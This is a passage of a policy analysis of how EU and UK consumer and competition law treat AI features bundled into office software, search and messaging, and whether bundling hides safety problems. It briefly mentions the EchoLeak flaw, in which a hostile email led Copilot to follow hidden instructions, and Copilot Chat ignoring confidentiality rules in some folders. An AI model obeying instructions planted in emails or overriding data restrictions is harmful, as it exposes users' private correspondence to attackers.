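The draft's ban on manipulative interfaces uses wording close to that of Article 25, but it would cover every company that deals with consumers through an online interface. That would include providers of email and office software, which Article 25 doesn't cover because they aren't platforms. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the draft also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, which unfair-practices law protects. A regulator could then challenge a free AI feature without having to show that it led anyone to buy something.

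The draft would also ban ten designs outright, including pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*) and refusals that companies have deliberately made complicated (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Such a list might outlaw some of the AI designs that Beignon and colleagues collected, such as prompts that offer "maybe later" instead of a plain no and then return. An AI feature that is free, already on and easy to turn off does not resemble any of the three banned designs named above.

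The draft requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and certain interactions with AI as examples. This rule might well cover a companion chatbot, but almost certainly not a button that summarizes email.

The European Commission considered a stricter version that would have turned such features off by default for everyone, but rejected it partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, objects that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in the public consultation preferred opt-in. This figure is weak evidence of what the public wants, because people choose whether to answer such consultations and it covers only those who already favored regulation.

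Another of the adviser's objections, that "providing an off switch should never become a convenient defense for manipulation," is harder to dismiss. The draft doesn't make clear whether a design with an off switch could still break the general ban. This matters because a court may give an off switch a lot of weight, as Judge Wise did in the lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail.

The proposal does set some defaults directly. For example, virtual currencies in games would have to stay off for children until a parent approved them. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI features in products that children use, although the proposed one covers only spending.

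The draft's rule on free trials comes closest to what happened to Microsoft's British subscribers. Christoph Busch, a law professor, and colleagues explain that a free trial could become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end. Busch criticizes the rule for leaving out trials that cost a symbolic amount, such as one euro. A bigger loophole for AI may be that a free feature within a paid subscription might not count as a trial. A company could then add an assistant at no charge and raise the price of the whole plan at renewal. The draft's renewal reminders would help customers only if they also mentioned the cheaper plan.

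Some researchers had wanted the law to go further. In May, the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a ban on design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy. Such a ban might have covered a default that a company chose mainly to raise its usage figures. But it would have been hard to apply, because nearly every default benefits the company that sets it in some way, and courts would have had to decide how much benefit to allow.

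Under the proposal, the European Commission could investigate some widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Today each country's regulator has to build its own case, as Italy's is doing.

### When a default is unsafe

The Microsoft cases protect people's ability to make an informed choice of plan and price. Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung, lawyers who follow technology disputes, say the Australian case concerns the marketing and pricing of subscriptions. The British regulator has even said it is "strongly in favour of AI adoption," according to TLT.

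If Microsoft had named the Classic plan in both emails, the main Australian claim would probably not exist, but Copilot would still make the same mistakes, and outsiders would know no more about how often it made them. None of the three regulators' cases covers the accuracy of Copilot's summaries or how well it resists hostile instructions in an email. Refunds may lead some people to give up Copilot, which would reduce their exposure to its failures, but only as a side effect.

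Consumer law can apply to safety when a company makes false claims about it, for example by advertising an assistant as reliable when the company's own tests show otherwise. In the United States, the FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no false statement.

In 2022, the FTC used this power against a default in the video game Fortnite. Its maker, Epic Games, had left live voice and text chat on by default, including for children and teenagers whom the game matched with strangers. The FTC alleged that some of them had suffered bullying, threats and harassment as a result. It also alleged that Epic's own employees had urged the company to make voice chat opt-in, and that the off switch Epic eventually added was hard to find. In the settlement, Epic agreed to keep chat off for young players unless they or their parents turned it on.

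An AI feature could be unfair for similar reasons, but a regulator would need evidence of all three parts of the test. The injury must be substantial. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be enough, so failures that are rare per use could count if they reach many users. People must also be unable to reasonably avoid the injury. An off switch weakens the case unless few people can find it or the feature fails in ways they don't notice. Google could reply that people are free to ignore AI Overviews or use the Web filter.

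The harm must also outweigh the benefits to consumers and competition. Judging this for AI Overviews requires the missing comparison between the conclusions people reach with and without them. Unlike outside researchers, an FTC investigator could demand the results of Google's own experiments to make that comparison.

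## How competition law treats bundled AI

The consumer cases about Microsoft 365 depend on what Microsoft told its subscribers. A competition authority can act even if a company told everyone the truth, because it examines whether a powerful company uses one product to keep rivals out of the market for another.

Bundling means supplying several products together, whether or not customers can also get them separately. It is common and usually legal. Tying is narrower, because the company supplies one product only if the customer also takes another. A dominant company that ties products may be breaking the law.

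### The test for illegal tying

EU law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. To show that a tie is an abuse, the European Commission has to establish four things.

| What the Commission must establish | The issue for an AI assistant in office software |
|---|---|
| The two are separate products | Whether customers would get an assistant from another company |
| The company is dominant in the market for the first | Whether businesses can realistically move to another office suite |
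| Customers have no real choice to take the first without the second | Whether they can get the suite without the assistant, and at what price |
| The tie harms competition | Whether rival assistants lose customers because of the tie rather than their quality |

The company can still defend the tie by showing that integration improves the product enough to outweigh the harm. An assistant built into Word can edit the paragraph on the screen, for example, while someone using a separate chatbot may have to copy text back and forth. But this doesn't justify a tie if customers could get the same benefit by adding an assistant of their choice to Word.

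The need to show two separate products gives companies a legal incentive to make AI harder to remove, because an off switch can be evidence that an AI feature is separable. A former Google employee suggested to NPR that this is why Search doesn't have one.

In 2001, a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by mixing the code of its browser, Internet Explorer, with that of Windows and by leaving the browser off the list of programs users could remove. The court accepted Microsoft's technical reasons for sometimes overriding a user's choice of default browser. It did not decide whether tying the browser to Windows was itself illegal. Because integrating software can bring benefits, it told the lower court to weigh them against the harm, and the government then dropped the tying claim.

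### Media players, browsers and Teams

The European Commission's best-known tying decision, from 2004, concerned Microsoft's bundling of Media Player with Windows. Microsoft argued that customers paid nothing extra for the player and could install others. An EU court rejected that argument in 2007. Because the player came with nearly every new PC, companies that published music and video had a reason to use its format, whatever its quality. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the player, but it charged the same price as for the full version, and hardly anyone bought it.

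In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show European Windows users a screen offering rival browsers. It then left the screen out of a Windows 7 update for about 14 months, and roughly 15 million people never saw it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. In a response to the UK regulator, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) cites this fine as a reason not to rely on voluntary promises about AI.

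The most recent case concerned Teams, which Microsoft had included in its office suites. The workplace chat company Slack complained to the Commission in 2020, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. On September 12, 2025, the Commission made commitments from Microsoft legally binding. Microsoft has to sell versions of the suites without Teams at a lower price, make it easier for rival products to work with its own, and let customers take their data out of Teams. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on interoperability and data last ten.

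The lower price addresses the obvious weakness of the media player remedy. But the case took five years, during which many offices settled on Teams. The Commission wrote in its decision, as quoted by the anonymous provider, that customers who already had Teams and thought of it as free were likely to "centralise on that solution" even if they also used a rival. The provider expects the same to happen with Copilot. The comparison is reasonable, but the provider presents the Commission's concerns as firmer findings than they were. The case ended with commitments from the company, without a ruling that it had broken the law.

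### The EU Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance so that regulators don't have to prove harm first. It applies to large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta, and only to the services named in each designation.

A gatekeeper must let people easily uninstall apps from its operating system, unless the system or device can't work without them. It must also let people change default settings that steer them to its own services. The act also restricts tying by barring a gatekeeper from requiring people to sign up for one major platform service in order to use another.

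These duties cover some AI features much better than others. Windows is a designated service, so the uninstalling rule applies to a separate Copilot app there. Office suites are not one of the act's categories, so Copilot inside Word falls outside these duties. Virtual assistants are a category, but the Commission's first designations, in 2023, did not include any. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings under the act to specify how Google must give other companies' AI the access to Android features that Gemini has. That could let a phone owner replace Gemini with an equally capable assistant, but it wouldn't help someone who wants no assistant.

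### The proposal to designate Microsoft

The UK's newer system lets its regulator, the CMA, write rules for an individual company once it has designated that company as having strategic market status. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) summarizes the conditions. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK, and its turnover must be above a threshold. The CMA must look at least five years ahead, but it doesn't have to show that the company did anything wrong.

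On October 16, 2026, the CMA proposed designating Microsoft for its business software, including office suites, PC and server operating systems, databases and security software. According to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026), the CMA said Microsoft had a "strong position" in all five because customers face barriers when they try to switch.

When it opened the investigation in May, the CMA named bundling, a lack of interoperability and default settings as possible limits on customers' choices. In October it said it would look further at whether customers are put off buying an alternative when Microsoft's package already includes similar features. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA also plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other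 providers compete with Copilot on equal terms. The CMA has not concluded that Copilot's place in the package is unfair.

The investigation covers organizations' use of the Copilot features in Outlook, Excel, Word and OneNote, but not use by individual consumers. A designation would therefore not directly help people who find Copilot in these apps at home.

Microsoft and the anonymous provider give different answers on whether Copilot is bundled because they mean different products. Microsoft (2026) told the CMA in June that Copilot is an "admin-controlled and optional paid add-on." This describes Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can use an employee's emails and meetings. The provider says Microsoft includes Copilot at no additional cost in the vast majority of its business licenses. It is referring to Copilot Chat, which works mainly from the web. The provider argues that this free version makes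 Copilot the default AI at work and leads customers towards the paid one.

Microsoft also argues that software companies compete by adding features, and that every major one now builds AI into its products. It cites ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and Gemini's 900 million monthly users.

The user figures are good evidence that Microsoft doesn't control the market for chatbots. They are weaker evidence about office software, where the provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the online business market. The user figures also show that many people want an assistant separately from an office suite, which would help prove in a tying case that the two are separate products. Microsoft's other evidence of choice comes partly from customers of Okta, which sells sign-in software. Those customers have already chosen another company for something Microsoft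 also sells, so they are probably more willing than most to mix products.

The provider would gain from the rules it proposes. It wants the CMA to stop Microsoft from presenting its own AI as the default or tying it to the office suite. It also complains that since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used individual Copilot users' interactions to train AI unless they opt out, while competitors have no equivalent data. A default can therefore strengthen a company's position in a way that a price comparison would not show.

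Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported the October proposal, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Their main complaint was the cost of running Microsoft software on rival cloud services, rather than AI. Microsoft called the scope too broad and said commercial success should not count as proof of entrenched power.

The consultation closed on November 13, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027, as the deadline for a final decision. Designation alone would not change how Copilot works. The CMA issued its order about publishers' content almost eight months after it designated Google. At that pace, a first rule for Microsoft would come in early October 2027, although the CMA could move faster or accept voluntary commitments instead.

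### Google's publishers gained a choice

The CMA designated Google's search service on October 10, 2025. At that point, Google could also use the pages that publishers supplied for ordinary search results in its AI products, and publishers had too little control over this. In December, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the same issue.

On June 3, 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers training and grounding (drawing on a page to write a particular answer). For answers in Search, publishers must be able to withhold a single page or a whole section of a site. Google may not rank a publisher lower in the ordinary results for using these controls. It must also give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers, and take reasonable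 steps to credit sources clearly and accurately.

The CMA relied partly on a power close to a ban on tying, which it used to stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its AI services alongside its traditional search engine. A newspaper can now refuse to appear in the AI answer and still appear in the links.

A person searching Google has no equivalent right. The order doesn't require an off switch for AI Overviews, so a reader who distrusts them still has to use a workaround. Google can also keep using the content of publishers who don't opt out. Several publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA saw no convincing case for more granular controls at this stage.

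Searchers may benefit indirectly, since the CMA expects clearer credits to help them check answers, though Pew found that people rarely click on the cited sources. The controls could also make some answers worse. For example, if careful medical publishers opted out and commercial health sites stayed, Google would have poorer material to draw on. The CMA must keep the order's effectiveness under review, and could compare the accuracy of AI Overviews on health questions before and after publishers start to opt out.

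### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In July 2025, the Italian Competition Authority opened a case that is closer to classic tying. Meta had put its assistant into WhatsApp that March without users asking for it. The authority suspected that Meta was using WhatsApp's user base to win the market for AI assistants. It was also concerned that people might come to depend on Meta AI, because its answers could become more useful as it learned about them.

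The case grew after Meta changed its terms in October 2025 to bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business platform. In December, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose similar temporary measures. Meta argued that chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes. In March, Meta said it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for a year, for a fee.

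These temporary steps don't settle whether Meta broke the law, and they concern other AI companies' access to WhatsApp more than the Meta AI button in the app. Letting ChatGPT back onto WhatsApp gives people another assistant to talk to, but adults still can't remove Meta AI. Only the original Italian complaint about preinstallation offers them an obvious way to get it removed.

### Effects on safety

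Competition remedies could reduce the harm from AI failures by giving customers more choice. A hospital that could combine Outlook with any assistant might choose the one that best resists hostile emails, or choose none. If different offices used different assistants, a faulty update would reach fewer people at once. But hardly anyone bought the version of Windows without the media player, so offering a version without AI may do little to reduce exposure. A rule against switching Copilot on by default would do more, unless another company's assistant took its place.

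Opening private data to more assistants is riskier. The anonymous provider wants Microsoft to give other companies' AI the same access to emails, documents and meetings as Copilot, with equivalent permissions and security. Customers could then use a better assistant without losing access to the data it needs to be useful. Microsoft says customers can already connect AI from companies such as Google and Anthropic, so the proposal would deepen existing access.

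Each assistant that can read a company's mail gives attackers another target. The EchoLeak flaw let them attack Copilot with a hostile email. If a company connects two assistants to every mailbox, and each has an independent 1% chance of obeying hidden instructions in an email, the chance that at least one obeys is 1.99%, almost double the chance with one assistant.

The provider also wants users to be able to export all of their work data from Microsoft 365. Microsoft's confidentiality rules may not protect the exported copies. Even inside Microsoft's system, Copilot Chat did not follow those rules in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and every new assistant would need to be tested on those folders too.

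Microsoft could exaggerate these dangers to protect Copilot. The Digital Markets Act addresses a similar problem by requiring companies to restrict access to their operating systems only as far as security strictly requires, and to justify any restriction. One useful check is whether Microsoft applies the same restrictions to its own assistant. The provider suggests going further and requiring Microsoft's AI to use only the connections open to everyone. Microsoft would then have a strong reason to keep those connections secure, although a flaw in one could expose customers of every assistant that used it.

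The CMA would have to consult the public before imposing a rule like this on Microsoft, and could add safeguards at that stage. It could require that another company's assistant stay disconnected until an administrator approves it, and that the administrator be able to limit the assistant to particular folders. A law firm could then let an assistant read its contract templates but not its clients' correspondence.

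## Whether bundling hides signs of unsafe behaviour

Competition law asks whether a bundle harms rivals. A bundle might also do harm of another kind, by hiding the signs that a feature is unsafe. The argument has four steps:

1. When a company sells an AI product separately, disappointed customers stop paying, and the company has a reason to find out why.
2. When the same AI comes inside an office suite, customers pay one price for everything and will keep paying as long as the whole suite is worth it.
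3. Sales of the suite are therefore a poor measure of whether the AI works.
4. A company that relies on sales may leave a harmful feature running for longer than if it had sold the feature separately.

### A bad feature in a good suite

Suppose an office suite is worth $100 a year to a user and costs $80. The maker adds an AI assistant that the user would pay $15 a year to remove. The suite is now worth $85 to the user, who still pays $80 because the alternative is having no suite.

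| Value of the AI to the user | Value of the suite with AI | Gain after paying $80 | Keeps the suite? | Would take the AI separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $110 | $30 | Yes | Yes, for less than $10 |
| −$15 | $85 | $5 | Yes | No, not even for free |
| −$25 | $75 | −$5 | No | No, not even for free |

The maker sells one suite to the user who likes the AI and one to the user who values it at −$15. Sales don't change until the second user's loss from the AI passes $20.

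Real customers differ, and some are always close to leaving. If their gains from the suite are spread evenly between $0 and $40, an AI that makes the suite worth $15 less to everyone will drive away the 37.5% who were gaining less than $15, a loss any company would notice. If the gains are spread evenly between $0 and $200, because people have years of files in the suite and colleagues who use it, only 7.5% will leave. Bundling therefore hides problems with the AI most when customers depend heavily on the main product.

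Even when sales fall, the cause may be unclear. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licenses for PC makers was 27% lower in July–September 2026 than a year earlier. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gives several reasons, including high demand the year before, when support for Windows 10 was ending, and PC makers using up their stock. The revenue figure alone doesn't show how many buyers Copilot put off.

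Sales can also make an unwanted feature look successful. Microsoft (2026) told investors that revenue from home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 rose 24% in April–June 2026 because it earned more from each subscriber. Growth slowed to 17% the next quarter as an earlier price increase began to drop out of the comparison. That increase presumably came with Copilot. If so, a subscriber who disliked the assistant but renewed at the higher price added as much to revenue as one who liked it.

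An off switch restores some of the lost information. In the example, a user who turns off the AI has the $100 suite again. The maker can count how many people have done so, although that count is only a minimum.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A company can hardly ignore customers who leave, but it may not learn why they left. Complaints can identify the fault, but they take effort to make and the company may not act on them.

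Bundling makes it harder to leave. The anonymous provider of AI services that wrote to the UK's competition regulator lists what keeps organizations with Microsoft, including trained staff, file formats and links to sign-in and security systems. It adds that public-sector contracts typically run for at least three years. A council that loses confidence in Copilot in the first year of a contract may have to wait until the third year to leave.

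The provider concludes that people use the free Copilot Chat because of how Microsoft distributes it, not because it is better. It offers no experimental evidence for this, but research on defaults makes it plausible that distribution explains part of the use.

Bundling may also make users less likely to complain. CFSL (2026), a coalition that campaigns against restrictive software licensing, argues that products in Microsoft's packages seem free, so customers are unlikely to pay for a competing one. CFSL was writing about sign-in and device management tools, but the same could happen with AI assistants. People who have never tried another assistant may accept errors they would complain about if they knew a rival made fewer.

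Hirschman also described the opposite effect, in which the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company loses its best critics. His example was the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed poor partly because the customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to trucks. By that reasoning, an administrator who can't get rid of Copilot for three years has a strong incentive to report its faults in detail. Theory alone can't settle whether bundling produces more or fewer useful complaints.

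An off switch can also hide problems. People who turn off an assistant because it makes mistakes no longer see or report those mistakes, and the users who remain may be less critical.

### Mistakes that users cannot judge

Customers can leave or complain over a fault only if they notice it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that buyers cannot judge even after using a product. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient has the same experience whether or not the appendix was diseased. Economists now call products with such qualities credence goods, because buyers have to take them on trust.

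A summary of a long email is often a credence good, because the reader uses it to avoid reading the email, and only the email would reveal that the summary had left out a deadline. The reader may discover the mistake when the sender asks why nothing has happened, but could easily blame the sender or their own memory. Other mistakes never come to light. Someone who chooses the worse of two insurance policies after a faulty comparison may be content with it for years. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, people who saw a wrong AI answer were about as confident as people who saw none.

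Not every AI feature is a credence good, whose quality users can't judge even after using it. A programmer can test a piece of code by running it, and the BBC could compare Apple's summary with its own headline. Failures that are hard to recognize are also different from rare ones, although many tail failures are both.

Selling an AI feature separately would reveal little about such failures. In an invented example, a paid email assistant makes one serious mistake per million summaries, and each mistake costs the user $1,000. Someone who reads 2,000 summaries a year has about a 1 in 500 chance of a mistake, an expected loss of $2 a year. If the assistant is worth $60 more to that person than its price, keeping it makes sense even if they know the exact error rate. Across 100 million such users, the assistant would still make 200,000 serious mistakes a year and cause $200 million of harm.

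Selling an AI feature separately is therefore a good way to find out whether people dislike it or whether it often makes obvious mistakes. Sales would give only weak warning of rare but serious failures, so bundling removes little evidence of them.

### What adoption figures measure

A company that bundles a feature can cite usage instead of sales, but a default inflates usage too. In a hypothetical word processor, a certain key opens the assistant. In a typical month, 40% of users press the key by accident at least once, and 5% use the assistant on purpose every week. If the two groups overlap only by chance, 43% count as monthly users, more than eight times the share who use the assistant regularly.

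Reported user counts also depend heavily on what they include. In October 2025, Microsoft reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across its products, but only about 150 million for its family of Copilots. The term "AI features" is broad enough to cover many people who never decided to use AI.

Growth rates are even harder to interpret without user numbers. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that Microsoft gave no new Copilot user numbers in October 2026. Microsoft instead said that daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year and that satisfaction was at a record high. A fivefold rise could start from a small base. Satisfaction scores can rise because the product improves or because unhappy users stop using it and no longer answer surveys.

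The maker has more informative figures, such as the opt-out rate, especially if it changes. If twice as many people turn a feature off after an update, the update probably bothered them. The maker could also report how many of the people who chose to turn the feature on were still using it two months later, which would leave out accidental use and most one-time curiosity.

Paid take-up is also informative, because customers spend money to get the feature. It is the only one of these figures that Microsoft regularly publishes for Copilot.

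### Thirty million paid seats

Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot to businesses as a paid extra, with one license, or "seat", per person. In January 2026 it disclosed 15 million paid seats, which did not include consumers or people using the free Copilot Chat (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*).

The latest Copilot count, from July 29, is over 30 million. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, calculated that this was about 7% of the more than 450 million business seats for Microsoft 365. By October, the number of seats had reached 470 million (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). Copilot's share would be 6.4% if its count had stayed at 30 million, but the count has probably grown since July.

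More than nine in ten business seats had no paid Copilot, even though most business licenses include the free version. Employers may have declined for many reasons, such as price or a preference for another company's assistant. But user counts for a bundled feature could not have shown that most customers wouldn't pay for Copilot separately.

The number of paid seats may also overstate how much people want Copilot. Directions on Microsoft reports that many customers get discounts of 20% to 40%. Employers decide whether to buy seats, and their employees may not use them. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, wrote in a leaked memo that only 20% to 30% of paid seats were in use in a given week, according to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*. He put paid seats at under 4.5% of the total, or about 20 million, so about 4 to 6 million people used them each week.

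| What the figure counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of any AI feature in a Microsoft product | October 2025 | 900 million |
| Monthly users of any Copilot | October 2025 | Over 150 million |
| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | July 2026 | Over 30 million |
| Paid seats in use each week, calculated from the leaked memo | Reported in July 2026 | About 4–6 million |

The figures cover different groups and dates, so the table doesn't show how many people drop out from one stage to the next. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower that is also low, at about six million daily Copilot users in February 2026, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT. That estimate may leave out people who use Copilot inside Word or Excel.

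Microsoft said on the July call that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams. This is hard to reconcile with the memo unless "engagement" describes only people who already use Copilot, rather than everyone with a license. Use may also have grown after the memo's figures were compiled.

Microsoft responded to the low take-up by telling staff in the memo that Copilot had to "earn the right to exist," according to CXM's *Copilot Now Has to Earn Its Keep, Microsoft Tells Staff* (2026), which credits The Information with the original report. The company also decided to merge its separate Copilot apps and drop two little-used features. This supports the first step of the argument, since a product with its own price came under pressure when few customers paid for it. But in the memo, Microsoft reportedly blamed too many separate products and unclear value. None of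 the accounts mentions wrong summaries or hostile emails, so even this signal was not about safety.

The number of paid Copilot seats may soon be a less reliable measure of demand for Copilot. Microsoft now sells a suite, E7, that combines Copilot with office, security and sign-in software and a tool for managing AI agents. It had sold millions of E7 seats by October. A company that buys E7 for the security software also gets Copilot, and if Microsoft counts those seats as Copilot seats, the total will measure demand for the whole package.

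Defaults also affect figures for paid use. Millward reports that usage-based billing would be on by default from December 1, 2026 for Copilot licenses aimed at smaller businesses, with a preset limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. The number of customers using these credits had grown by over 75% in the previous quarter. Future growth will partly reflect businesses that never changed the setting.

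A survey can still detect changes in preference that sales figures don't show. Futurism's *Abandon Ship* describes a Recon Analytics survey of more than 150,000 US customers. Among people who paid for Copilot, the share who preferred using it fell between July 2025 and January 2026, while Microsoft was reporting strong growth.

### Why a bundle might reveal more

A feature that reaches more people also generates more reports. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake once in a million runs, and users report 1% of those mistakes. On average, the maker gets its first report after 100 mistakes, which takes about 1,000 days if the tool runs 100,000 times a day and one day if it runs 100 million times a day.

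Wide release reveals the fault years earlier, which helps, particularly if smaller companies use the same model and can learn from the report. But with either tool, about 100 people have suffered the mistake by the time it is found. If the repair takes another 30 days, the small tool makes three more mistakes and the large one 3,000. People who never chose the feature may also be less likely to recognize a mistake or know where to report it. If they report one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, ten times as many mistakes will happen before the maker hears of one.

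Well-known companies also attract outside scrutiny. Journalists examined AI Overviews, and security researchers found EchoLeak in Copilot. A large company has more to lose from a scandal, because customers who stop trusting its AI may also stop trusting its email and file storage. This could make a company that bundles AI more careful than one that sells only an assistant, at least about failures likely to become public.

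Business customers have more influence than households. They can demand discounts, refuse the paid version and run trials before they buy. Microsoft says NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which it saved an average of 43 minutes a day. That figure measures time saved. To find mistakes, a trial would have to compare summaries with the originals. Businesses can also keep records for compliance. Paying customers reported that Copilot was using confidential emails. Households benefit from this scrutiny when they use the same software, but not when a fault affects only the home version.

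Competition makes it easier to leave a suite. In the earlier example, the AI had reduced the user's gain from the suite to $5. If a rival suite without AI offered a gain of $12, the user would switch unless moving cost more than $7. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, argues that Microsoft's position is not entrenched because Google's office suite has long been gaining share. It also says Copilot has to compete with ChatGPT, Claude and others.

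That competition is more useful to people who want better AI than to people who want none. Google puts Gemini into its office apps, and ITIF cites many of the newer alternatives as examples of AI disrupting office software. Browsers give people a clearer choice. Mozilla's *Old habits die hard* says that Firefox's switch for blocking AI stays set after updates, and Mozilla uses this to distinguish itself from Microsoft.

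Besides sales, the maker can also see how often people open a bundled feature, abandon it or turn it off. Microsoft dropped Copilot Podcasts, which made audio summaries of documents and meetings, because few people used it. Bundling therefore hides more from outsiders than from the maker, although the maker can't tell from these records which plausible summaries were wrong.

### Fewer Copilot buttons in Windows

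Windows is a good test of both sides of the argument, because it comes with most PCs and many people can't easily replace it. In 2026, Microsoft removed several AI features that these customers disliked, which it would have had little reason to do if customers who can't leave had no influence.

In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (March 20, 2026), Microsoft promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points," starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) says this followed months of criticism over faulty updates and unwanted AI. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* attributes the change to customers' objections.

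Sales may have contributed. Directions on Microsoft (2026) suggested in March that two events had pushed the Windows team to act, though it presented this as a possibility and not as something Microsoft had confirmed. One was an update that broke many PCs and that Microsoft had to recall twice. The other was holiday sales data showing that AI features had not increased sales of new PCs. If the firm is right, sales of a bundle did carry some information, because Microsoft had expected AI to attract buyers and it hadn't. But the data couldn't show whether buyers disliked the AI, didn't trust it or didn't care.

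Complaints are the better-documented cause. Mozilla, which competes with Microsoft in browsers, argues that such retreats teach people their only real option is to complain until the company gives in. In Hirschman's terms, users turned to voice (complaining) because exit (leaving) was difficult. Copilot's business figures showed little sign of discontent over the same period. Neowin's *"Microslop" memes aside, Microsoft says Copilot is booming* contrasts the growth Microsoft reported with the anger of users, who had coined the nickname over low-quality AI.

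The complaints seem to have been mostly about annoyance and reliability. Microsoft divided its March plan into performance, reliability and craft. The reliability section covers crashes, drivers and updates, while AI comes under craft, along with less noise, fewer distractions and more control. The plan doesn't mention wrong answers, and its short passage on security doesn't mention AI. Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report from July, likewise describes the changes as simplifying AI and focusing it on what is most valuable to customers.

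A company may not state all of its reasons, but what Microsoft removed fits this explanation. Microsoft had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Snipping Tool and Photos by May, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026). In Notepad, it renamed Copilot "Writing tools" but kept the AI, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026). In October, Microsoft announced that it would remove eight Copilot commands from File Explorer, but the functions remain available elsewhere, according to Claessens's *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (2026).

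At a trade fair in September, Microsoft said it wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*). Removing a button can reduce how many people use the feature, perhaps by preventing accidental use, but renaming a button doesn't make the answers more accurate.

The retreat therefore supports the claim that people can influence a bundled product without leaving it. Microsoft's new extension for hiding AI in Bing and its simpler controls in Teams also support it. But a company that responds mainly to complaints about visible AI has an incentive to make AI less visible. A Notepad user who gets a misleading rewrite from "Writing tools" may not realize that the feature uses Copilot's technology. There is no evidence that Microsoft intended this, and some users may find the new name clearer.

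Microsoft dealt with known safety faults separately. It fixed EchoLeak after researchers reported it privately, and fixed the confidentiality fault after customers described it. These reports came from people who could identify a specific fault, and no public campaign was needed.

### Which signals bundling changes

Bundling clearly makes it harder to learn from sales whether people want an AI feature. It probably has little effect on whether tail failures show up in sales, because few would show up there even without bundling. The table shows the effect on each signal.

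| Signal | Likely effect of bundling | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and cancellations | Weakens them, especially when customers depend on the main product | Theory, illustrated by Microsoft's revenue from home subscriptions |
| User counts | Inflates them, if the feature is also on by default | Experiments on defaults and the gap between Microsoft's own counts |
| Comparison with rival products | Weakens it, because fewer people try an alternative | Theory and submissions from Microsoft's critics |
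| Opt-outs and repeat use after an active choice | Leaves them intact, if the maker offers the choice and counts the results | Reasoning; Microsoft doesn't publish these figures for Copilot |
| Audits and security research | Leaves them intact, and may attract more of them to a widely used product | Recorded cases, without a comparison group |
| Complaints about visible problems | May strengthen them, because more people have the feature and fewer can leave | Hirschman's theory and the Windows retreat |
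| Users noticing plausible mistakes | Changes little, because such mistakes are hard to notice in any product | Theory, supported by the trial of wrong medical answers |

The last step of the original argument, that bundling keeps unsafe features running for longer, is supported only by theory. None of the recorded cases allows a comparison of the same fault in a bundled product and a separately sold one. The claim that a company will be more careful because a scandal could damage its whole suite is also untested.

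Researchers could test both claims when a flaw affects a model that some companies have bundled into a larger product and others sell as a separate assistant. They could compare how long each company took to learn of the flaw and to repair it, and how many times the feature failed in the meantime. They would need to adjust for the number of users, since a popular product would probably get its first report sooner even if bundling made no difference.

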